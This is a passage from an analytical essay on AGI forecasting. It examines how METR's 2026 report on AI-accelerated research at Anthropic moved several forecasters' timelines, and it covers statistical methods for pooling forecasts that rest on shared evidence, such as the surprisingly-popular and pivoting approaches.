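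The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier at about the same time and partly for the same reason. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's series the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

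Kokotajlo and Lifland gave four main reasons for revising their forecasts. The first three were the new version of METR's time horizon series, new AI systems measured on it, and a shorter estimate of its doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The fourth was that a new Anthropic model had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. A single revision by METR therefore moved at least two published forecasts. If METR had made a mistake in choosing the new tasks, it would have affected both.

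The three forecasters were uneasy about depending so much on one series. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does, and people disagree about whether the trend will keep getting steeper. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the level of AI capability needed. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

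A simple version of the uplift method shows what went into it. Let $u$ be the uplift today, $u^*$ the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and $D$ the doubling time of uplift minus one. The time remaining is then

$$D \log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates imply $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028.

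To estimate today's uplift, Kokotajlo considered an experiment by METR, a survey of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate by Greenblatt. Anthropic's staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5 months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. With 3.5 months, the simple model gives November 2027, about six months earlier than with 5 months. Counting Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three separate sources would therefore give extra weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions.

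All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. The agreement was some evidence of this, since revenue reflects what customers pay and has little to do with METR's tasks. But the methods differed only in how they set the capability an Automated Coder would need. They shared the rest of the model, including how fast AI would progress towards that capability, so their agreement couldn't confirm those parts. Within three months, METR reported a pace of progress that was very unlikely under the model.

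### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. METR staff had spent more than eleven weeks with the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

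The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of an index of benchmark scores that Epoch AI publishes. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

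METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Readers could check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and its stated aim in doing so was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it were unsure how to combine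 it.

The report still gave forecasters something earlier forecasts had lacked: a review of the company's data by an evaluator that took no payment from it. Outsiders had previously depended mostly on AI companies' own accounts of their progress. But almost every AGI forecaster would now read the same very informative document, and no outsider could inspect the most important evidence for it.

### The updates that followed

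Cotra (2026) responded the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calling the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted version. Greenblatt helped with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post.

Cotra asked how much AI must be speeding up researchers in order to double the overall rate of progress. Suppose better algorithms normally supply a share $s$ of progress and larger training runs supply the rest. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $f$ such that

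$$sf + (1-s) = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 1+\frac1s$$

A share of two thirds gives 2.5 and a share of one half gives 3, which matches the range Cotra considered reasonable. Cotra used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures. Cotra assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 therefore needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

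Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at a factor of about 12, and Cotra found the match surprisingly good. But the match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because many self-reports would have fallen within the range that METR's estimate implies. If algorithms supply half of progress and AI causes the whole acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 translates into a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 25, before allowing for harder discoveries. Both figures also came from inside one company, and METR had interviewed some of the company's staff.

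The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues wrote that many factors had influenced them but that METR's report was the biggest single source. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had at that time put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. By the November post, all its authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

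They used several methods to reach that date. One extended the trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try. Another was Forethought researcher Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself.

| Method | What it relies on | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reports of how much AI speeds up research work | Mid-2028 |
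| Automation levels | A graph that Anthropic published of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per benchmark point | Benchmark scores and estimates of AI's effect on research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's model | AI progress that keeps accelerating as AI improves | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only those simulations that match METR's estimated speed-up | February 2027, or later with an extra condition |

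Five of the six methods point to 2027, but the methods are far from independent. The filtered model uses METR's estimate directly, and the model's results helped the forecasters decide which settings were plausible for the research taste method. Anthropic supplied the automation graph, so if the company measures its own progress badly, the error could affect most of the table. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an earlier argument from agreement that used the same graph, in which Todd extrapolated it to near-full automation by the end of 2027 and remarked that this matched other methods.

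On 18 November, Davidson (2026) responded in *Updates from METR report*, updating strongly towards AI automating its own research soon, taking METR's findings at face value. Davidson updated only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Davidson divided this process into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made the first step look much stronger, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger, though computing power for experiments could still hold back the second. Davidson linked to the AI Futures Project's post and felt less bullish than the project seemed to be. The project had by then used Davidson's model in its own forecast, so each had contributed to or commented on the other's work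 within nine days.

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano were already influential in 2022. They were among the five people whom respondents to Clarke's survey had named most often. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) described Christiano's new predictions and the AI Futures Project's update as two prominent reactions to METR's report. If people still deferred to the same names, the report could have reached them several times through forecasters they had trusted for years.

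On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which presents further evidence from tests of publicly available models. METR could run these tests without Anthropic's internal data, so they are a partly separate check. But METR carried out both studies, and it warned that the relevant capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks have a similar problem, because its models are approaching the maximum scores on many of them. As tests become less informative, everyone who relies on them risks making the same error.

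### Forecasters who read the same evidence differently

Forecasters who shared evidence still reached different dates. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made only minor updates after METR's report because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid acceleration. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for one of its models. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. How much the report surprised forecasters therefore depended on how much they had believed the companies. By 18 November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

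After writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. METR had studied how fast AI was taking over AI research, but not whether an excellent AI researcher could soon produce a system that beats top experts at virtually everything. Many people who forecast later dates doubt that it could. Progress outside AI research might depend on data that are slow to collect.

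Tadepalli also suspected that much of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training. This objection matters for pooling because it would affect several forecasts at once. If AI accounted for 40% of the doubling instead of 80%, the AI Futures Project's speed-up of 1.7 would fall to about 1.3, near the top of what Greenblatt had expected, and Cotra's estimate of the labour speed-up would also fall. Their forecasts differ in many ways, but both relied on the 80% figure, as did Davidson's strong update.

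The biggest disagreement is with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered its eighth survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's experts give a median date of 2050 and its superforecasters give 2047. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI by the 90th-percentile professional, with the cost limit described earlier, while a footnote uses the looser standard of outperforming "top human performance". Neither definition explains the whole gap between the panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's.

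LEAP's members had seen METR's series, because they had to forecast it for the survey. When the survey opened, the best AI system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The experts' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. At METR's old estimate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 8 hours in about 17 months, in September 2027. At Kokotajlo's four months, it would do so in early 2027. These doubling times may not apply exactly to the 80% horizon, but the median expert clearly expected the trend to slow a lot.

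METR's horizon series rose quickly while the survey was open. The median expert predicted that the longest horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

LEAP's members had also changed their minds less than the AI Futures Project. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over three months, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project had moved their dates for AI that outperforms top experts about a year and a half earlier. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but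 they suggest that LEAP's members gave recent AI progress much less weight.

An error in METR's measurements would affect the AI Futures Project's dates far more than LEAP's, which is a good reason not to treat AGI forecasters as a single source. But LEAP's later dates don't show that its members had private evidence. They may have started from a prior that favoured later dates, expected obstacles outside software, or looked at the chart only briefly. LEAP also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so its dates can't be a considered rejection of that report.

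### Counting one report once

Everyone who moved to an earlier date in November may have been right to do so, because METR's report was surprising and detailed, and Todd had just found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow. But it would be a mistake to treat each person's update as further evidence for an earlier date.

Suppose a pooler gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and METR's report is three times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The report should raise the pooler's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Now suppose four forecasters read the report, and each correctly multiplies their own odds by three. A pooler who treats their four updates as separate evidence multiplies the odds by $3^4 = 81$ and ends at 95%. People can make the same mistake without a formula if they shift their estimate a little each time another respected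 forecaster announces an earlier date.

A logarithmic pool of the four forecasts correctly counts the report once. If the report raises everyone's log-odds by $\ln 3$, the weighted average also rises by $\ln 3$. A pooler who then adjusts the pooled figure for the report would count it twice, because the forecasters have already included it.

The later updates still had some value of their own, because each can help a pooler interpret the report. Cotra worked out what a doubling would imply for research labour, Davidson distinguished two conclusions that readers might have confused, and Tadepalli found a possible cause that METR's public findings had left open. None of the three could test METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic had redacted them.

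## Whether overlap can be measured before AGI arrives

Many AGI forecasters read the same documents, but a pooler needs to know how strongly their errors are correlated, which a list of shared reading doesn't show. For company earnings or elections, researchers can measure this by waiting for the results and comparing them with the forecasts. Nobody can do that yet for AGI, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to measure the correlation.

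### Why close agreement doesn't reveal a common error

Write forecaster $i$'s date as

$$x_i = T + C + e_i$$

where $T$ is the true arrival date, $C$ is an error that every forecaster shares, and $e_i$ is an individual error. As with the analysts who read one chart, the common error cancels out of the differences between forecasts, so their spread measures only the individual errors.

More forecasts can't fix this, because they depend on the arrival date $T$ and the common error $C$ only through their sum. Suppose the forecasts centre on 2032. The common error is −3 years if AGI will arrive in 2035, and −13 years if it will arrive in 2045. The forecasts are equally likely in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other. The pooler has to rely on prior beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how large a common error could be.

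The table shows what this means for ten forecasts whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 5 years.

| Standard deviation of the common error | Error correlation ρ | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 5.2 years |
| 10 years | 0.8 | 10.1 years |
| 15 years | 0.9 | 15.1 years |

The ten forecasts would look equally scattered in every row. Agreement between groups is just as ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its LEAP panel, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, not many more than chance would produce. Each group had at least 68 members, so most of their individual errors would have cancelled out. The groups would have agreed about equally well whether they were all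 nearly right or all wrong by the same amount.

Forecasters' stated ranges seem to offer a way out. If forecasters are calibrated, the variance each one states covers both the common and the individual error, while the variance between forecasters covers only the individual error. The correlation is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{variance between forecasters}}{\text{average stated variance}}$$

If the forecasters' dates have a standard deviation of 5 years across the group, and each forecaster states a standard deviation of 8 years, then ρ is 1 − 25/64, or about 0.61.

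LEAP's published figures allow a rough version of this calculation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of the total variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty within each person's forecast and 51% to disagreement between people. The formula gives ρ = 1 − 51/49, or about −0.04, which would mean that the experts had no error in common. That is hard to believe, because they follow the same news about the same technology. More likely, their ranges were too narrow. If ρ were really 0.5, their typical errors would be about 1.4 times as large as they stated. Overconfidence can therefore easily make shared errors look independent, though the 49/51 split is an average over many different questions and may not hold for AGI dates.

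### Methods that wait for the outcome

In 1998, Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens showed how to separate common from individual error in stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Let $D$ be the variance of $N$ analysts' forecasts, and let $SE$ be the squared error of their average once the company reports its earnings. On average, $D$ equals the individual error variance, and $SE$ equals the common error variance plus $1/N$ of the individual one. Solving for the correlation gives

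$$\rho = \frac{SE - D/N}{SE + (1-1/N)D}$$

Suppose ten analysts' forecasts have a variance of 4 and their average misses by 3 cents. Then ρ is (9 − 0.4)/(9 + 3.6), or 0.68. If the average had missed by 1 cent with the same forecasts, ρ would be 0.13. One company's result gives only a noisy estimate of ρ, so researchers average over many companies and quarters.

The bias, information and noise model of Satopää and co-authors also needs known outcomes to separate information from noise. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and how often the events happen. Information is the extent to which forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes, and noise is the variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes.

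$SE$ is not yet available for AGI. AGI's arrival will eventually provide a single value, but too late to help anyone plan. Resolved questions about other AI milestones provide more values, but anyone who uses them to pool forecasts must assume that forecasters' errors on those questions resemble their errors about AGI.

### Comparing written reasons

People who explain their forecasts reveal some of their evidence. In LEAP's first three surveys, experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation, and all participants together wrote 1.7 million. Someone pooling the forecasts could list the sources each panelist mentions and count how many each pair shares.

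The difficulty is turning shared sources into a correlation. Suppose forecaster $i$ gives source $k$ a weight of $a_{ik}$, and the sources have independent errors with variances $\sigma_k^2$. Then

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k a_{ik}a_{jk}\sigma_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_{ik}^2\sigma_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k a_{jk}^2\sigma_k^2}}$$

Suppose two forecasters each combine METR's time horizons with one private source, and all three sources are equally reliable. If one forecaster gives METR a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3, their errors have a correlation of 0.33. If both give it 0.9, the correlation is 0.99. Counting citations would not distinguish these cases, because both forecasters would cite METR in each.

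Few written explanations contain weights. According to Murphy and colleagues, the average expert explanation was 92 words long, which is enough for a reason or two. Forecasters also tend to leave out what they take for granted, which may be what the whole panel has in common, and they don't always mention that they took a date from someone else. Comparing explanations can therefore establish that two forecasters share something, but a source's absence from the explanations is only weak evidence that they don't share it.

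The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look for "schools of thought" on the panel by running clustering algorithms on people's forecasts and then analysing their explanations. Starting with the explanations, as Wilson and colleagues suggested for grouping experts, would be better for detecting double counting. Two people who extend the same chart but expect different slowdowns could end up in different clusters of forecasts, even though an error in the chart would affect both. Wilson and colleagues grouped experts by profession as a substitute in their work on dams, but this looks unpromising for LEAP because people in different professions gave such similar answers.

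Overlap should be easier to measure among AI forecasting systems, which can log every document they retrieve. Li and colleagues chose which documents their AI forecasters would share. But a log doesn't record how much each document influenced a forecast, or the training data that language models have in common. Researchers needed questions with known answers to measure the correlations between models from different families.

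### Watching which forecasts move together

If several forecasters change their dates within days of a report, they have probably used it. The size of each change is also some evidence of how much weight the forecaster gave the report, which a citation doesn't provide. This method works only if forecasters update promptly and no other important news arrives at the same time.

Forecasts can move together even when forecasters share no evidence, so the timing of the moves matters. Suppose everyone starts at 2045 and AGI will arrive in 2033. Forecasters who each gather separate, reliable evidence will all move earlier over the following years because 2045 is too late. A sudden shared shift after a dated event is therefore better evidence of overlap than a shared drift over a year.

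Recent changes in AGI forecasts illustrate both problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from 2031 to 2033 in the year to February 2026. During 2025, Greenblatt also became more doubtful that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The same disappointments may have caused both changes, but nobody can tell which ones from a year of news.

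Greenblatt's reasoning also shows how forecasters can share evidence without their forecasts moving together. METR's fast trend made extrapolation look safer, which was some reason to raise the chance of full automation by 2033. But Greenblatt gave more weight to the fact that 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible, and lowered the estimate. A forecaster who used the same series but gave more weight to the first point would have raised it. Their changes would be negatively correlated, even though an error in METR's measurements would have misled both.

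LEAP shows a similar mixture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Nine months of the same public news clearly hadn't pushed everyone in one direction. Some may have interpreted the news differently, and others may just have answered a vague question differently the second time.

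METR added its Mythos result three days before the 2026 survey closed, so comparing answers from before and after could also show how strongly panelists relied on METR. But the later group had only a few days, might not have noticed the result, and may have differed from people who answered promptly.

A randomised experiment would avoid that last problem. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes one on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company results. The researchers restricted what information users could see for randomly chosen stocks, and found that the more independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. In November 2015, Estimize stopped showing users the consensus before they made their own forecasts. The researchers needed the companies' actual results to measure accuracy, but not to measure how much the information changed users' forecasts. LEAP's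 organisers could show a new METR result to a random half of the panel and compare the two halves' AGI dates the same week.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how much forecasters rely on new evidence. It would not detect an assumption that they all already held and that no event had challenged, because such an assumption would not change their forecasts.

### Asking forecasters to predict one another

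Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (2019), found a way to learn about shared evidence without seeing it. They ask each person to make a forecast and to guess the average of everyone else's forecasts. Someone who knows that others have seen the same chart, but not the same private evidence, will expect the others' forecasts to be closer to what the chart suggests.

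In the shared-signal model used earlier, everyone sees a shared signal $s$, and forecaster $i$ also sees a private signal $t_i$. With a weight of $w$ on private evidence, the forecast is

$$f_i = (1-w)s + wt_i$$

To predict the others, the forecaster knows $s$ but has to guess their private signals. Those signals are centred on the true date, so the best guess for each one is the forecaster's own estimate of that date, $f_i$. The prediction of the others' average is therefore

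$$g_i = (1-w)s + wf_i$$

For example, let $s$ be 2030 and $w$ be 1/2. Someone whose private evidence points to 2038 forecasts 2034 and expects the others to average 2032.

Averaging both equations over all the forecasters gives two equations with two unknowns, the shared signal and the average private signal:

$$s = \frac{\bar g - w\bar f}{1-w}, \qquad \bar t = \bar f + \frac{\bar f-\bar g}{w}$$

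Now suppose ten forecasters give an average date of 2032 and predict, on average, that the others will say 2031. With $w = 1/2$, the shared signal is (2031 − 1016)/0.5 = 2030, and the private signals average 2032 + 1/0.5 = 2034. A weight of 1/2 means that the shared signal is exactly as reliable as one private signal, so the best estimate counts all eleven signals equally:

$$\frac{2030 + 10\times2034}{11} \approx 2033.6$$

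Earlier, the same correction required the pooler to know what the common chart implied, but here the second question supplies it.

The second question also measures the overlap. In this model, the error correlation ρ between two forecasts is exactly $1-w$, where $w$ is the slope of a line fitted to people's predictions of the others' average against their own forecasts. If someone who forecasts 2028 expects the others to average 2029, and someone who forecasts 2036 expects them to average 2033, their forecasts differ by eight years and their predictions by four, so $w = 4/8 = 0.5$ and ρ = 0.5.

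This method avoids the problem of the common error by assuming that private signals are right on average. If every forecaster's private evidence has the same hidden flaw, the method corrects for the shared signal but not for the flaw.

The estimate of $w$ can also be wrong. People often overestimate how much others think like them, which would make the slope too steep and make the overlap look too small. The table keeps the two averages at 2032 and 2031 and changes only $w$.

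| Weight on private evidence | Shared signal | Average private signal | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2030.9 | 2042.0 | 2036.7 |
| 0.25 | 2030.7 | 2036.0 | 2034.8 |
| 0.5 | 2030.0 | 2034.0 | 2033.6 |
| 0.75 | 2028.0 | 2033.3 | 2033.2 |

The correction is in the same direction every time, and its size changes little unless private evidence has very little weight. Unfortunately, that may be the relevant case for AGI. Some forecasters may also have no private evidence at all. If only a proportion $p$ of a large crowd has any, the best estimate becomes

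$$\bar f + \frac{\bar f-\bar g}{pw}$$

as Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, explains. With $p$ and $w$ both at 1/2, the estimate is 2036.

Palley and Soll therefore also propose a cautious version, the minimal pivot, which moves the average by $\bar f-\bar g$ and needs no estimate of $w$ or $p$. Here it gives 2033. Rilling's neutral pivot moves the average twice as far, to 2034. Rilling proved that in a large crowd that fits the model, moving the average by any multiple of $\bar f-\bar g$ from 0 to 2 gives an expected squared error no larger than the plain average's, whatever $p$ and $w$ are. Larger multiples might do better but don't have that guarantee.

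### Coins, groceries and calories

To test the method, Palley and Soll had people predict the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin. Everyone saw one shared sample of flips, and some or all also saw an extra sample. The researchers knew each coin's true bias, so they could measure the error exactly. Between 101 and 125 people judged each coin, according to Peker's *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (2022). In a separate study, 49 people estimated the prices of groceries from pictures.

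The table gives the typical error of each method (the root mean squared error) as Rilling later calculated it from the data.

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has their own extra flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have their own extra flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people all see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
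| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% when everyone had separate private evidence. When the better-informed people all had the same extra coin flips, it cut the error by only 8%, which could have been chance. This case violates the assumption that people's private evidence is separate, and it may be the closest to AGI forecasting, where a few well-informed groups read one another's drafts and see much the same unpublished results.

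Palley and Soll also found that pivoting worked best for nearly fair coins and less well for heavily biased ones. They suspect that some participants already believed coins are usually fair. That belief would have pulled both their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts towards 50, so it wouldn't have shown up in the gap between the two. AGI forecasters could likewise share an assumption, such as that trends in computing will continue, without thinking of it as shared evidence.

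The best distance to pivot varied greatly between tasks. Rilling worked out afterwards which multiple of $\bar f-\bar g$ would have been best in each of twelve datasets, including trivia questions, basketball results and the calories in pictured food. The best multiples ranged from 1.5 to 7.8, which would put the estimate from the ten AGI forecasters anywhere from 2033.5 to 2039.8. The method reliably improved on the average in these tests, but it didn't find the best correction by itself.

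Peker's alternative, which doesn't require choosing a multiple, compares the share of forecasts above the average forecast with the share of predictions of others' forecasts above it. In a large crowd with no shared error, the two shares should match. If half the AGI forecasts are later than the average but 80% of the predictions of others' forecasts are, the average is probably too late, and Peker's rule picks the date with only 20% of forecasts before it. In the coin data, the mismatch closely tracked how misleading the shared flips had been. In groups of more than about 30 people, the rule had the lowest error of the methods Peker compared. Rilling's neutral pivot also performed poorly in groups of about five. These methods could therefore suit a panel such as LEAP, but not someone pooling one forecast from each of five organisations.

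### Dividing out what everyone knows

Chen, Fine and Huberman had asked a more direct question in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (2002, revised 2004). Groups of nine to eleven Stanford students had to identify the true state out of ten. An urn held three balls for the true state and one for each of the others, and the students saw some draws privately and some in common. They then distributed 100 tickets over the states twice. In "Make Your Best Bet" they gave their own probabilities. In "What Do We All Know" they earned more for matching someone else in the room, which gave them a reason to use only the public draws.

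If $p_i(s)$ is student $i$'s probability for state $s$, and $q(s)$ is the probability that public evidence alone supports, the pooled probability is

$$P(s) \propto q(s)\prod_i \frac{p_i(s)}{q(s)}$$

leaving out an adjustment for each student's attitude to risk. This is the independence pool with the public forecast in place of the prior, so it counts public evidence once. Suppose four AGI forecasters with separate private evidence each give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, but say that what everyone knows supports only 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. Each has private evidence that multiplies the odds by 4/3. The pooled odds are 3/4 × (4/3)⁴, or 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70%.

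The researchers scored each method by its distance from the forecast of someone who had seen every draw. In the table, 0% is a perfect match and 100% is no better than treating all ten states as equally likely. For the third column, the researchers used students' own reports of what was public, divided out the public evidence, and did not add one copy back. The last column uses the draws that really were public.

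| Public draws | No correction | Corrected from students' reports | Corrected from the true public draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by everyone | 157% | 62% | 21% |
| Two, seen by everyone | 205% | 56% | 18% |
| One, seen by everyone | 152% | 43% | 22% |
| One, seen by half the group | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Two different draws, one shown to each student | 58% | 66% | 31% |

In three of the five sessions, double counting made the pooled forecast less accurate than one made with no information. Asking students which draws were public recovered much of the lost accuracy, but using the actual public draws worked far better. In the last session, the correction based on students' answers made the forecast worse because different students had seen different public draws, so there was no single set of shared information to correct for. The same problem is likely in AGI forecasting when academics,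 forecasting enthusiasts and AI company staff each follow different sources.

### LEAP's question about its own panel

LEAP's first survey came close to asking panelists to predict one another's answers. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario.

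The share of votes an expert predicts for an outcome isn't the probability they give it. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress "rapid" if it is and 5% to do so if it isn't. Their expected share is 47.5%. Another expert might be sure that progress will be hard to classify and that 47.5% of the panel will call it rapid. Both predict the same share, though only the first thinks there is an even chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

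The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated and included no reminder of what they were meant to estimate. Some may have entered their own probabilities for the scenarios, and others their prediction of how the panel would vote. The LEAP team changed the report's wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. In the corrected wording, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also adopted, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and using separate questions for anything the organisers wanted to score.

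Even if everyone had understood the question, it couldn't supply the data that Palley and Soll's method needs. The method requires each panelist's own forecast and a separate prediction of what the other panelists are forecasting now. The question collected only one number per scenario, and that number was about how the panel will judge events in 2030, after seeing them. LEAP's later AGI question, which depends on whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, has the same two limitations.

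In its 2022 risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute measured "intersubjective accuracy", or how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list such measures among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. Organisers have used them to judge individuals, but participants' predictions of one another could also help to separate shared from private evidence.

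For AGI, a survey would need to ask each person for a date and for their prediction of the other respondents' average date. The organisers could score the second answer as soon as the survey closed. They would have to ask before publishing any results, preferably about a milestone that no platform already covers. Otherwise, respondents could look up the Metaculus median or LEAP's last result, and forecasters who repeat a published average reveal nothing about the evidence behind it. If they all predicted the group's average correctly, $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ would be equal and the method would make no correction, however much evidence they shared.

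## Whether AI forecasters have been wrong together

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI dates yet, but many forecasts about nearer AI milestones have resolved. Comparing unresolved forecasts with one another can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share, but once the outcome is known, the error shows up as misses in the same direction. In most of the large misses on AI questions since 2022, the forecasts were too low because AI improved faster than forecasters expected. But there are enough exceptions to rule out a single error shared by every forecast.

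### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had underestimated it too, both in a March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030 and as a member of the LEAP panel.

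LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, went out of date especially fast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The table includes this forecast with the ones Todd scored.

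| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 14%. Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
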